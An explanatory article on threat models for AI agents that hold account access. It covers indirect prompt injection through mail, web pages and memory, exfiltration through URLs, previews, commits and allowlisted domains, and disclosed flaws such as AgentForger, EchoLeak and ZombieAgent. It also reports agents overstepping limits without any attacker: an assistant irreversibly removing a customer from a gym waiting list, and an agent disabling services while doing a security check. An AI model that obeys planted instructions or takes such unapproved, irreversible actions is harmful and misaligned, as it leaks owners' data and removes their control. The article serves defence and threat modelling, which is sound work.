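# Security threat models for AI agents with account access

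## What is at stake when an AI agent holds account access?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. People give agents access to their email, files, code and payment services so that the agents can do work there. That access also makes agents worth attacking. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, may be able to steer the agent into acting for them with its owner's permissions. Agent security is the study of what can go wrong in this way, how often it does, and which protections are worth their drawbacks.

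### The parts of an agent

A freelance developer who sells a small web application might connect an AI assistant to her mailbox, the private repository that holds the application's code, and a translation service. The service bills her for every request that carries her API key, a string of characters that identifies her account.

One morning she asks it to go through the overnight mail and fix whatever bug a customer has reported. The language model can only output text, so it acts by writing requests, such as "fetch the unread messages". The *harness*, the software around the model, recognises the request, contacts the mail server and adds the messages to the text the model works from. The model then outputs another request, perhaps to search the repository for the faulty function, and the harness carries that out too. The cycle repeats until the model has drafted a reply to the customer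 and stops. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarised this as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A *tool* is any function that the harness lets the model call, such as reading a message, editing a file, running a command, or sending a reply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the harness covers everything except the model's reasoning. Since every action passes through the harness, a fixed rule there can block an action regardless of what the model outputs.

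The mail server checks only a *credential*, whether the developer or her assistant is using it. A credential is a password, API key, token or browser session that lets its holder act as the account. A well-designed harness attaches the credential to each call itself, so that the key never enters the model's text. But keys often sit in a configuration file in the project folder, and an agent with a file-reading tool can open that file like any other.

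### Data, credentials and actions

The threat model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists two things to protect: the confidentiality of the data an agent can reach, and the integrity of consequential actions such as payments, writes and sends. Credentials should be listed separately, because the harm from losing one develops differently over time.

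The first risk is a data leak. The agent can read the developer's correspondence, her customers' names and complaints, and her unreleased code, and she can never take back a leaked copy. But the leak is limited to what the agent could reach while an attacker was steering it, and it ends when she shuts the agent down.

Someone who steals a credential no longer needs the agent, so none of the harness's rules apply. A leaked API key can be used from a machine in another country until it expires or the developer revokes it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, attributes such thefts to organisations leaving keys unchanged, sharing them among several agents, or protecting them poorly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues,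 2025) describes eleven attacks on agent products, several of which targeted credentials. One took over a DeepSeek user's account by stealing a session token from the user's browser. Others extracted secrets from the environment of the coding agent Devin, and API keys from a settings file that Claude Code could read.

Many services let people reset a password by email, so the messages in a mailbox can serve as credentials as well as data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagined a message that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them. An attacker who received those emails could take over any account whose password can be reset through that mailbox.

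The assistant can also write to customers as the developer, change her code, delete her files and spend her money. An attacker who wants one of these things doesn't need to extract any data. *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), from the digital-rights nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists impersonation through one's own accounts among the things to guard against. Some of this damage is reversible. The developer can restore a deleted branch from a backup, but she cannot unsend a message, and an altered release may have reached her customers before she notices it.

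### A threat model for the assistant

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, from whom, through which routes it could be attacked, and what would happen if protection failed. EFF's *Your Security Plan*, written for ordinary people with phones and laptops, covers the *asset*, the *adversary*, the *consequence* of failure and its *likelihood*, as well as how much trouble the owner will go to and who can help. For an agent, it helps to add the *route*, since the agent itself creates new ones. The table below sketches a threat model for the developer's assistant, with rough judgements in the last column.

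| Asset | Adversary | Route | Consequence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and customer details | A stranger who knows the address | Instructions in a message, then a reply or link that carries data out | Private letters leak; reset emails open other accounts | A crude attempt costs one email, so it could happen to anyone; a tailored one needs a motive |
| Private code | A rival, or a thief looking for flaws to exploit | Text in a bug report; a malicious plugin | Copied code | Low for an obscure application, higher once it has many users |
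| Translation API key | Someone who wants free service | The assistant reads the key from a file and sends it out | Bills until she revokes the key | Moderate: a thief has no need to care whose key it is |
| Power to send, change, delete and pay | A fraudster, or nobody at all | Planted instructions; a vague request from the owner | Lost work or money; customers harmed in her name | Depends mostly on what she lets it do unsupervised |

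Adversaries differ in how they can reach the agent. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of a widely known open-source agent, distinguishes an outsider who can only plant content, a supplier who tampers with plugins or packages, and a malicious customer on a shared platform who tries to break out of his own compartment. The developer is exposed to the outsider every time she receives mail, to the supplier only when she installs something, and to the malicious customer only if she rents the assistant from a hosting service.

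Likelihood is the hardest part of a threat model to estimate and the easiest to confuse with capability. EFF points out that a mobile phone provider can see all of a customer's call records, but the risk that it will publish them to hurt her is low. Similarly, the set-up determines whether a stranger can email the assistant, but whether anyone will try to attack it that way depends on what they expect to gain and what the attempt would require.

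### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known shortcut for spotting a dangerous set-up. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content. Because a model cannot reliably tell these apart from its owner's instructions, it may follow them and send the private data to the attacker. Willison notes that a single tool can supply all three conditions. His example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, which anyone may file, read private repositories, and publish proposed code changes.

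The developer's assistant also meets all three conditions. Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing it to find the latest client contract and send it to an outside address. What the stranger gets depends on which condition the developer removes.

If she removes the private data, she might run the assistant on a separate mailbox for public enquiries, with no repository and a browser that holds no logins. The planted instructions may still work, but the most they can fetch is the other enquiries in that box. Her contracts, her code and her reset emails are elsewhere. (The key has to be out of reach too, or it becomes the prize.)

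She could instead cut off the untrusted content by letting the assistant see only her own code and mail from senders she has approved, one of the limits the Frontier Model Forum suggests for an email agent. The assistant could still read everything valuable and send it out, but the stranger would have no obvious way to ask for it. The practitioner's guide *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) treats this as probably the easiest condition for most people to change. That seems right for a coding assistant, but not for one that has to answer customers. Untrusted content can also still get in, because an approved sender can forward a stranger's message, and researchers usually class file contents, tool results and saved memory as untrusted.

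An agent that cannot communicate with the outside can still read both the stranger's instructions and the contract, but it cannot send the contract out. Removing the "send email" tool is not enough to achieve this. Willison counts any web request as a channel, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. A comment on a bug tracker also works if the public can read the tracker. A partial restriction still helps, because if the harness allows mail only to approved recipients and blocks the other channels, the contract can go only to people the developer has already chosen.

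The three conditions do not have to be present at the same time. An assistant with persistent memory can store a planted instruction on Monday, when it has nothing worth stealing, and act on it on Thursday, when it has the contracts open. Checking each session separately would miss this. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends splitting work into sessions that each lack one condition, but much of the safety in that approach comes from having a person read the file that passes from one session to the next.

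The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still do a good deal of harm. If the developer's assistant had no private data and no open channel to the outside, but could still delete branches and issue refunds, a planted instruction could make it wipe out a week's work or pay a fraudster without leaking anything confidential. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the files.

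An AI agent with account access can cause harm even when there is no attacker. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than an Australian gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant could not undo it. Deng and colleagues describe a worse case from a test, in which an agent asked for a basic security check ended up changing the firewall and stopping services until nobody could reach the system. So besides checking for the trifecta, the developer needs to consider the worst thing the assistant could do without stealing anything.

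### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is a long-standing term in computer security for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

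The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and could not specify which authority to use for which file. He proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would then have had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

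The developer's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because a stranger who can't open her repository can send text to the assistant, which can. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes this adversary as one who "controls content, not code", and reports the same gap in three current toolkits for building agents. By default, the toolkits limit which tools the model may call and may check that a request has the right form, but none of them checks whether a particular refund to a particular account is allowed. A well-formed request to pay the attacker therefore goes through, much as a valid file name did at Tymshare. The records may look normal afterwards because the payment went out under a trusted identity.

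The comparison has a limit. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" because nothing inside it separates instructions from data. He therefore wants designers to assume that confusion will happen and to limit the damage, which he measures by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also endorses a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. While the developer's assistant reads a stranger's email, it would be able to do only what she would let that stranger do. This strict standard rules out most of what makes a mail assistant attractive.

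### What researchers assume the attacker knows

David C's measure gives an upper bound, and most research on agent attacks also considers something close to the worst case. The threat model in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The attacker knows the agent's tools, the format of its calls and the templates of its prompts. In the "single-task" version, he also knows the exact request the user will make and details such as file names and recipients' addresses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets him keep revising the attack against it. Deng and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who cannot see the model's internal workings.

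It is reasonable to assume a well-informed attacker, because many harnesses are open source and a defence that depends on secrecy fails once somebody publishes the details. But real attackers may know less than this assumption allows. *AttriGuard* (2026) considers both a "realistic" attacker, who does not know the user's task and cannot see the session, and an "adaptive" one, who knows the task and the defences and watches the agent's inputs and outputs as it runs. An adaptive attacker targeting a developer would have to know that she will ask for a bug fix this morning and what her files are called, which a spammer sending one text to ten thousand addresses would not know.

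Suppose, for illustration, that a fully informed attacker succeeds in half of his attempts, and that one project in a thousand faces a single such attempt in a year. A project's yearly chance of a loss from that source is then 0.5 × 0.001, or one in two thousand. A laboratory test measures only the 0.5. The 0.001 depends on who might attack and what they want, and it can differ enormously between two projects that run identical software. Similarly, a low success rate for attackers who know nothing about the task is weak evidence that a project is safe from an attacker who has learned its file names.

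## How can text that an agent reads take over its accounts?

The main way text can turn an agent against its owner is *prompt injection*. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines this as an attack in which someone other than the user or the AI misleads a model by putting malicious instructions into its conversation. The injection is *indirect* when the attacker plants the instructions in content that the agent fetches while working for someone else.

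Prompt injection is older than today's agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 2022, when people found that they could make GPT-3 drop its earlier instructions by telling it to ignore them, and Willison named the technique. At that time, the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues instead put instructions on web pages, which Microsoft's Bing Chat read on behalf of an unsuspecting user.

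### Commands and data in one sequence

When the freelance developer asks her assistant to fix the bug reported in her overnight mail, the harness assembles a text for the model. It includes general instructions from the assistant's maker (the *system message*), her request (the *user message*), the model's own earlier output, and the emails, which count as *tool output*. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives all of this as a single sequence, with special markers that show each part's message type. The model processes the sequence as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token should come next.

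Nothing enforces the border that the markers draw between commands and data. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which keep the form entry apart from the command so that the database never executes the entry. A language model has no equivalent, because a marker is just another token in the sequence and its effect on the output depends on the model's training.

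Labelling text by its source may not protect an agent very much. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then took text that real users had written, relabelled it as tool output, and ran it through four models. The classifier should have identified tool output if the models had gone by the label, but it rated the text 76–88% likely to be a user's, depending on the model. The style of the text, which an attacker can control, outweighed its label.

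Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it was summarising a web page. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, which sometimes claimed that the user had written the command. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and in 70% when it rated the command most like user text. This is a correlation, but another of their experiments suggests that style is a cause. Models complied with harmful requests in 61% of attempts when the text imitated a model's own reasoning, but in only 10% when the same arguments were written in a different style. The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles better.

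### Training models to rank their instructions

AI companies try to train models to follow the markers more reliably. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed this, and OpenAI now ranks system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's, then tool output. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) gives an exact rule for applying the ranking. The rule starts with every possible response and works down the ranking, keeping only the responses that also satisfy the instructions at each level. If no responses would remain, it ignores that level's instructions. So if a system message says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for the PIN, the model should refuse.

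Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple conflicts of this kind while a second model kept writing new messages to make it break the ranking. Some tasks penalised it for refusing harmless requests, because a model can otherwise score well by refusing everything. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the model before and after training. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained version, up from 33. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers. On a fixed set of injection attacks against agents, the model's score rose from 44% to 100%.

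A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts. When the same researchers froze the trained model and trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily. The defending model's training made attacks harder but did not rule them out.

Ranking by source also gives little protection when instructions don't conflict. Under the rule above, the model follows any instruction in tool output that is compatible with everything ranked higher. He and colleagues note that OpenAI's published policy gives tool output no authority by default, which in principle closes this gap. But the developer wants her assistant to act on what customers write. An honest request in one email and a malicious request in the next have the same label, so the model can't use the ranking to tell them apart.

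*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) proposes a new way to generate examples for this kind of training. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

### From a planted email to a stolen contract

The stranger who wants the developer's latest client contract sends an email that looks like a customer's bug report, with a passage that presents forwarding the contract as a normal part of dealing with the bug. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this kind of social engineering rather than blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. The message reaches the assistant because the developer chose during setup to let it read mail from anyone.

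How she words her request that morning also matters. If she asks for a list of reported bugs, forwarding a contract is plainly outside the task, but if she tells the assistant to deal with whatever has come in, the planted request looks more like part of the task. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI advises users to give explicit instructions instead of broad ones.

The harness then fetches the email. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into two functions, selecting what the model sees and turning the model's output into actions. During selection, the harness could mark the email as untrusted, leave out messages that the task doesn't need, or run a detector for planted instructions. But a polite request in a bug report contains little that a detector could flag, and David C warns that attackers can avoid any list of forbidden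 phrases by rewording their instructions.

The model's training may then lead it to describe the bug and ignore the rest of the email, which ends the attack. Otherwise, it outputs a request to search the developer's files for the contract, though nothing has leaked yet. A harness that checks only whether the assistant may search files would allow the search, but one that grants access task by task would refuse it, because fixing the bug requires the code and not the client folder.

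Once the contract is in the model's context, the model outputs a request to email it to the stranger. The harness could reject an unfamiliar recipient, or show the developer the whole message and ask for her approval. But if she approves requests out of habit, she may approve this one too. If the request gets through, the mail server receives an ordinary message with a valid credential and sends it.

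The limit on file access and the check on recipients work however the stranger words his email, but he can keep rewording it until neither the detector nor the model's training stops it.

### Who can write where the agent reads

Email is only one of the ways an attacker's text can reach an agent. The table compares the main entry points by who can write to them and gives examples from the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues collected.

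| Entry point | Who can write there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post a comment | A page that planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT (2024) |
| Mail and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the address | An invitation that made Google Assistant operate smart-home devices (2025) |
| Shared documents | Colleagues, and outsiders if the owner accepts their files | A shared file that made Google's Gemini leak company data (2025) |
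| Repository issues and tickets | Anyone with an account, if the tracker is public | A GitHub issue that made a coding assistant insert a backdoor (2025) |
| Repository files | Contributors, and the authors of any code the owner downloads | Source code that planted lasting instructions in the coding tool Windsurf (2025) |
| Tool descriptions and plugins | The supplier | A malicious tool server that stole conversation histories (2025) |
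| Other agents' messages | Anyone who can mislead one of the other agents | Instructions that spread from agent to agent in a research system (2024) |
| Stored memory | Normally the user and the agent; an outsider has to go through another entry point | Memories that made ChatGPT fetch new orders from GitHub (2024) |

Email and public issue trackers are the easiest channels for an attacker to use, because anyone can write to them for free and the agent's job is often to read whatever arrives. An attacker who uses a web page also has to get the agent to visit it, but the page can be on someone else's site. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, took over ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, with a single comment on X. A list of approved websites is therefore weak protection if strangers can post on those sites.

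Tool descriptions are harder for an attacker to reach but more valuable. A description specifies what a tool does and when to call it, and harnesses commonly load it whether or not the task requires the tool. *From LLM to agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) explains that a supplier can exploit this by putting malicious instructions in the description from the start or by changing the tool after the owner has approved it.

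Even correct labels of where text came from can get lost when one agent delegates work to another. The harness may then present text from a file or web page as if the user had typed it, a weakness that He and colleagues exploited in all six coding harnesses they tested.

### Instructions that outlast the session

Without persistence, an attacker has to plant his instructions again for every session. One of the two forms that Brodt and colleagues distinguish is *retrieval-dependent* persistence, in which the text sits in a mailbox, calendar or document and takes effect whenever the agent fetches it again. The stranger's email persists this way with no extra work on his part, because the assistant will read it again if the developer asks next month for a summary of all bug reports.

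*Retrieval-independent* persistence uses the agent's long-term memory, such as the "memories" ChatGPT carries between conversations. The planted text influences every later session, whatever the topic. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could write instructions into ChatGPT's memory that made it keep leaking data. A month later he demonstrated a version whose stored instructions made ChatGPT check a GitHub page for new commands, so the attacker could change them at any time.

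An injection is particularly hard to deal with once it is in an agent's memory. Ruan and colleagues include false facts and forged authorisations among the things an attacker might store there. Suppose a stranger's email leads the assistant to save a note that an outside address belongs to the developer's accountant. The note remains even if she deletes the email. Weeks later it looks like any other fact about her business, and nothing connects it to the email unless the harness recorded its source.

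Planted text can also take effect later in the same session. In a technique called delayed tool invocation, an attacker writes instructions for the agent to act only once the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". Brodt and colleagues explain that this gets around defences that stop an agent from changing its plan while it reads untrusted content, because the agent acts later, in response to a real message from the user.

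### When a stranger can simply ask

An attacker who can talk to the agent directly doesn't need to plant text for it to read. If the developer put her assistant on her website to answer support questions, each visitor's message would arrive as a user message, with the same rank as her own requests. Better labelling wouldn't help, because these messages would already be correctly labelled as user messages. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent set up as a public challenge, to transfer $47,000 from the cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. Brodt and colleagues attribute this to social engineering, such as posing as an administrator.

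Account takeover through text that an agent reads is mainly a failure of access control. A support assistant can expose much less data if it can read only one visitor's order, after verifying his identity, than if it can read the developer's whole mailbox.

### AgentForger

A forged link can submit an attacker's instructions as if the owner had typed them. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (July 2026) disclosed such a flaw, called AgentForger, in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which lets employees build an agent by describing what they want it to do. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder page could contain instructions, which the page submitted automatically when it loaded.

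An attacker could email an employee a genuine ChatGPT link containing the attacker's instructions. If the employee was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents, and had already connected a service such as Outlook or Slack, one click was enough to make the agent builder follow them. The builder created a new agent, attached the connected services, turned off the setting that requires approval before sending mail, and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. No new permission screen appeared because the employee had authorised the services earlier. On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for tasks from the attacker and emailed back the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes tests in which the agent mapped the organisation, found a database password in Slack, and sent phishing messages to colleagues from the employee's own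 account.

AgentForger is an AI version of *cross-site request forgery*, in which a link or web page causes a logged-in browser to send a request that its user never intended. The planted email works only if the model gives a stranger's text more authority than its label allows. AgentForger did not depend on that mistake, because the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the employee's own instructions.

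Zenity Labs blames two design choices. The builder ran text from a link without asking for confirmation, and it let that text change the approval settings. Unlike indirect injection, both have ordinary engineering fixes. OpenAI removed the link feature on 8 June 2026, four days after receiving the report. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says nobody had detected any abuse.

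### The promptware kill chain

A *kill chain* lists the stages of an attack so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. In January 2026, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi proposed one for *promptware*, their term for prompts that work like malware by exploiting an application's language model. The table below applies their seven stages to the planted email and to AgentForger.

| Stage | Meaning | Planted email | AgentForger |
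|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | Yes, when the harness fetches the email | Yes, through the link |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past a safety rule or other restriction | Unnecessary if the assistant can already send mail | Yes, by turning off approvals |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what it can reach | Barely; it searches for one file | Yes, by mapping the organisation |
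| Persistence | The attack survives the session | Only if the assistant reads the email again or stores something from it | Yes, through the schedule |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | No | Yes, through the inbox |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other people or systems | No | Yes, through phishing of colleagues |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | The contract leaves | Passwords and files leave |

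The planted email needs only the first stage and the last. Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip or combine stages, and that initial access may be sufficient if the model would perform the requested action anyway. This is normally the case for an agent with account access. A mail assistant is meant to send email, so the attacker often has no safety rule to break.

This also limits the advice that follows from the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter essay with the same title, recommends assuming that initial access will happen and breaking the chain at a later stage. That works well against attacks like AgentForger, where a defender could cancel the schedule or block the attacker's emails. But the planted email succeeds within a few tool calls, so the final action is almost the only later stage to break. For short attacks, the permissions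 on those few calls matter more than anything else in the chain.

Brodt and colleagues also argue that attacks are getting longer. None of their three cases from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case covered more than five, and only two had command and control that ran through prompts. AgentForger came later and arguably covers all seven. However, Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, and most were demonstrations by security researchers, who have reason to show how far an attack can go. The trend is good evidence that products now give attackers more to exploit, but much weaker evidence about what ordinary attackers do, since a thief who only wants the contract can stop once he has it.

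## How do data and credentials get out?

By the last step of the planted-email attack, the assistant has the developer's client contract in its context, and the stranger needs a way to receive it. An *exit channel* is any action, by the agent or by software that handles its output, that delivers information somewhere an attacker can read it. Sending an email is the obvious example, but many others are features people think of as reading or displaying something.

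### Web addresses, images and previews

A web request can carry private text in its address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that sites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who runs the site only has to read the log to get the text.

Data can leak without anyone deliberately opening a page, because chat programs load images automatically. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) explains that planted instructions could make ChatGPT display an image whose address contained private data. Slack and Discord also fetch links in messages to show a title and thumbnail, and *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) warns that these previews could leak data in the same way. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that the open-source agent OpenClaw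 had this problem in its default Telegram set-up. When the agent wrote its owner a message containing a link to the attacker's site, the messaging app contacted that site to build the preview. One line in OpenClaw's settings turns the previews off.

If nothing loads automatically, the attacker needs the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. Copilot could collect information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

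The owner may see nothing wrong while an agent leaks data. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put a secret in an agent's context and asked the agent to summarise a web page whose hidden description contained instructions. The agent leaked the secret in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on its final answer missed 95% of those leaks, because the answer was a harmless summary. The 89% leak rate is weak evidence about leading models, since the experiment used a small open model and left the secret in plain view. The 95% miss rate probably applies more widely, because a check of only the answer will miss a leak that happens before it.

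### Comments, commits and build logs

An agent that works in public can leak a secret just by posting it. *Comment and Control* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an attack in which the title an outsider gave a proposed code change led coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal a repository's keys. The attacker received the keys through GitHub itself, so none of the agents had to contact an unfamiliar server.

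Secrets also leak through *commits*, the saved changes that make up a code repository's history. A security professional writing on the blog ironPeak had approved a coding assistant's commands without much thought, and later found that the assistant's settings file recorded them, including database passwords and API keys. The blogger had committed that file along with the code. Deleting the file would not have removed the secrets, because a repository's history keeps old versions.

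Accidental leaks of credentials are common. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that scans for leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits. That was 34% more than the year before, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). Commits that developers wrote with Claude Code leaked secrets at twice the baseline rate. This doesn't show that the assistant caused the difference, since the developers who use it may work faster or on different kinds of projects. GitGuardian also stresses the human factor.

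Many projects also have a *build pipeline*, a series of automated steps that test and publish the code. The pipeline needs credentials to publish, and anything an agent prints there may end up in a log that outsiders can read. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that a version of Claude Code for GitHub pipelines could expose those credentials when it processed text from strangers.

### Why blocking the internet is hard

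Disconnecting the agent from the internet would close most of these channels, but few agents can work offline. If the model runs on another company's servers, everything the harness puts in its context already travels over the internet. A coding agent also has to download software packages and upload code. In practice, "blocking the internet" therefore means allowing connections only to listed sites. For example, Docker's *Policies*, part of the documentation for a product that isolates coding agents, describes a "Balanced" setting that permits connections to AI providers, package managers, code hosts and registries of ready-made software images.

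An allowlist controls which sites the agent connects to, but not what it sends there or who can collect it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its network filter does not otherwise inspect traffic, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. An attacker can have a repository on GitHub, just as the developer does. OpenAI adds that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted address can end at an untrusted one.

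In January 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default connect only to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) relays PromptArmor's finding that planted instructions could still make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the list restricted domains but not accounts. PromptArmor demonstrated this with one of Anthropic's smaller models and a file containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began changing the product, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

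OpenAI has adopted a narrower rule for ChatGPT. Before the agent automatically fetches an address, the software checks whether that exact address is in an index of the public web, which OpenAI builds without access to anyone's conversations. An address containing the developer's private text is very unlikely to be in the index. If the address is missing, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. This is a better test than a site's reputation because it checks the address, which is what might carry the secret. But it covers only leaks through the address, and only in the features that use the check. The security blog Embrace The Red points out that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the check when they build new features.

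Allowlists are still worth having, and Lan and colleagues found that network controls worked considerably better than warnings in the prompt. But data could leave through any useful destination on the list. Stricter lists also cause more interruptions, and OpenAI worries that frequent false alarms teach people to click through them.

### EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Researchers have demonstrated every step of a leak, from planted text to stolen data, in widely used products. In January 2025, a team at Aim Security found that one email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal information. The employee who received it did not have to click anything, only ask Copilot a work question later. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could read the employee's mail and any file the employee could open, so all of that was potentially exposed.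 The attack worked because Copilot combined a stranger's email with internal documents when it prepared an answer, and because the program that displayed the answer trusted any request to an approved Microsoft domain.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and listed it in the public register of software flaws the next month as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type. It affected a real product, but Microsoft reported no attacks on customers.

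ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that compiles reports from the web and from accounts the user has connected. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's site, because the service let text in a stranger's email determine where the agent sent a request. The request came from OpenAI's cloud, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might not have recorded it. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

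In response, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it opened. But the new rule still allowed addresses that the attacker had supplied, and in September Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported that data could still get out. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that the attack could reach Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's chat history and ChatGPT's stored memories. A malicious file could also plant instructions in those memories, so that later conversations leaked too. In another version, the attack collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same email to each of them.

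Radware sells protection against attacks like this and has reason to make them sound alarming, but the company that handles OpenAI's bug reports reproduced the result. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report. During that time, customers could have reduced their exposure by disconnecting accounts, but they had little chance of spotting a leak that ran entirely on OpenAI's servers.

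### Coding agents in build pipelines

In July 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security described similar failures in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he tested the companies' own repositories, using the default configurations they ship. He started with an ordinary-looking bug report, which an agent in the pipeline would read before any person did.

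Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets when the harness approved a command because the command only read information, and a later step published the output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged said. Anthropic patched each flaw he reported and paid him for it, but he kept finding new ways to extract secrets, including one that needed no connection to an attacker's server. He concluded that the individual repairs were sound but that the harness still treated any information that was safe to read as safe to pass on.

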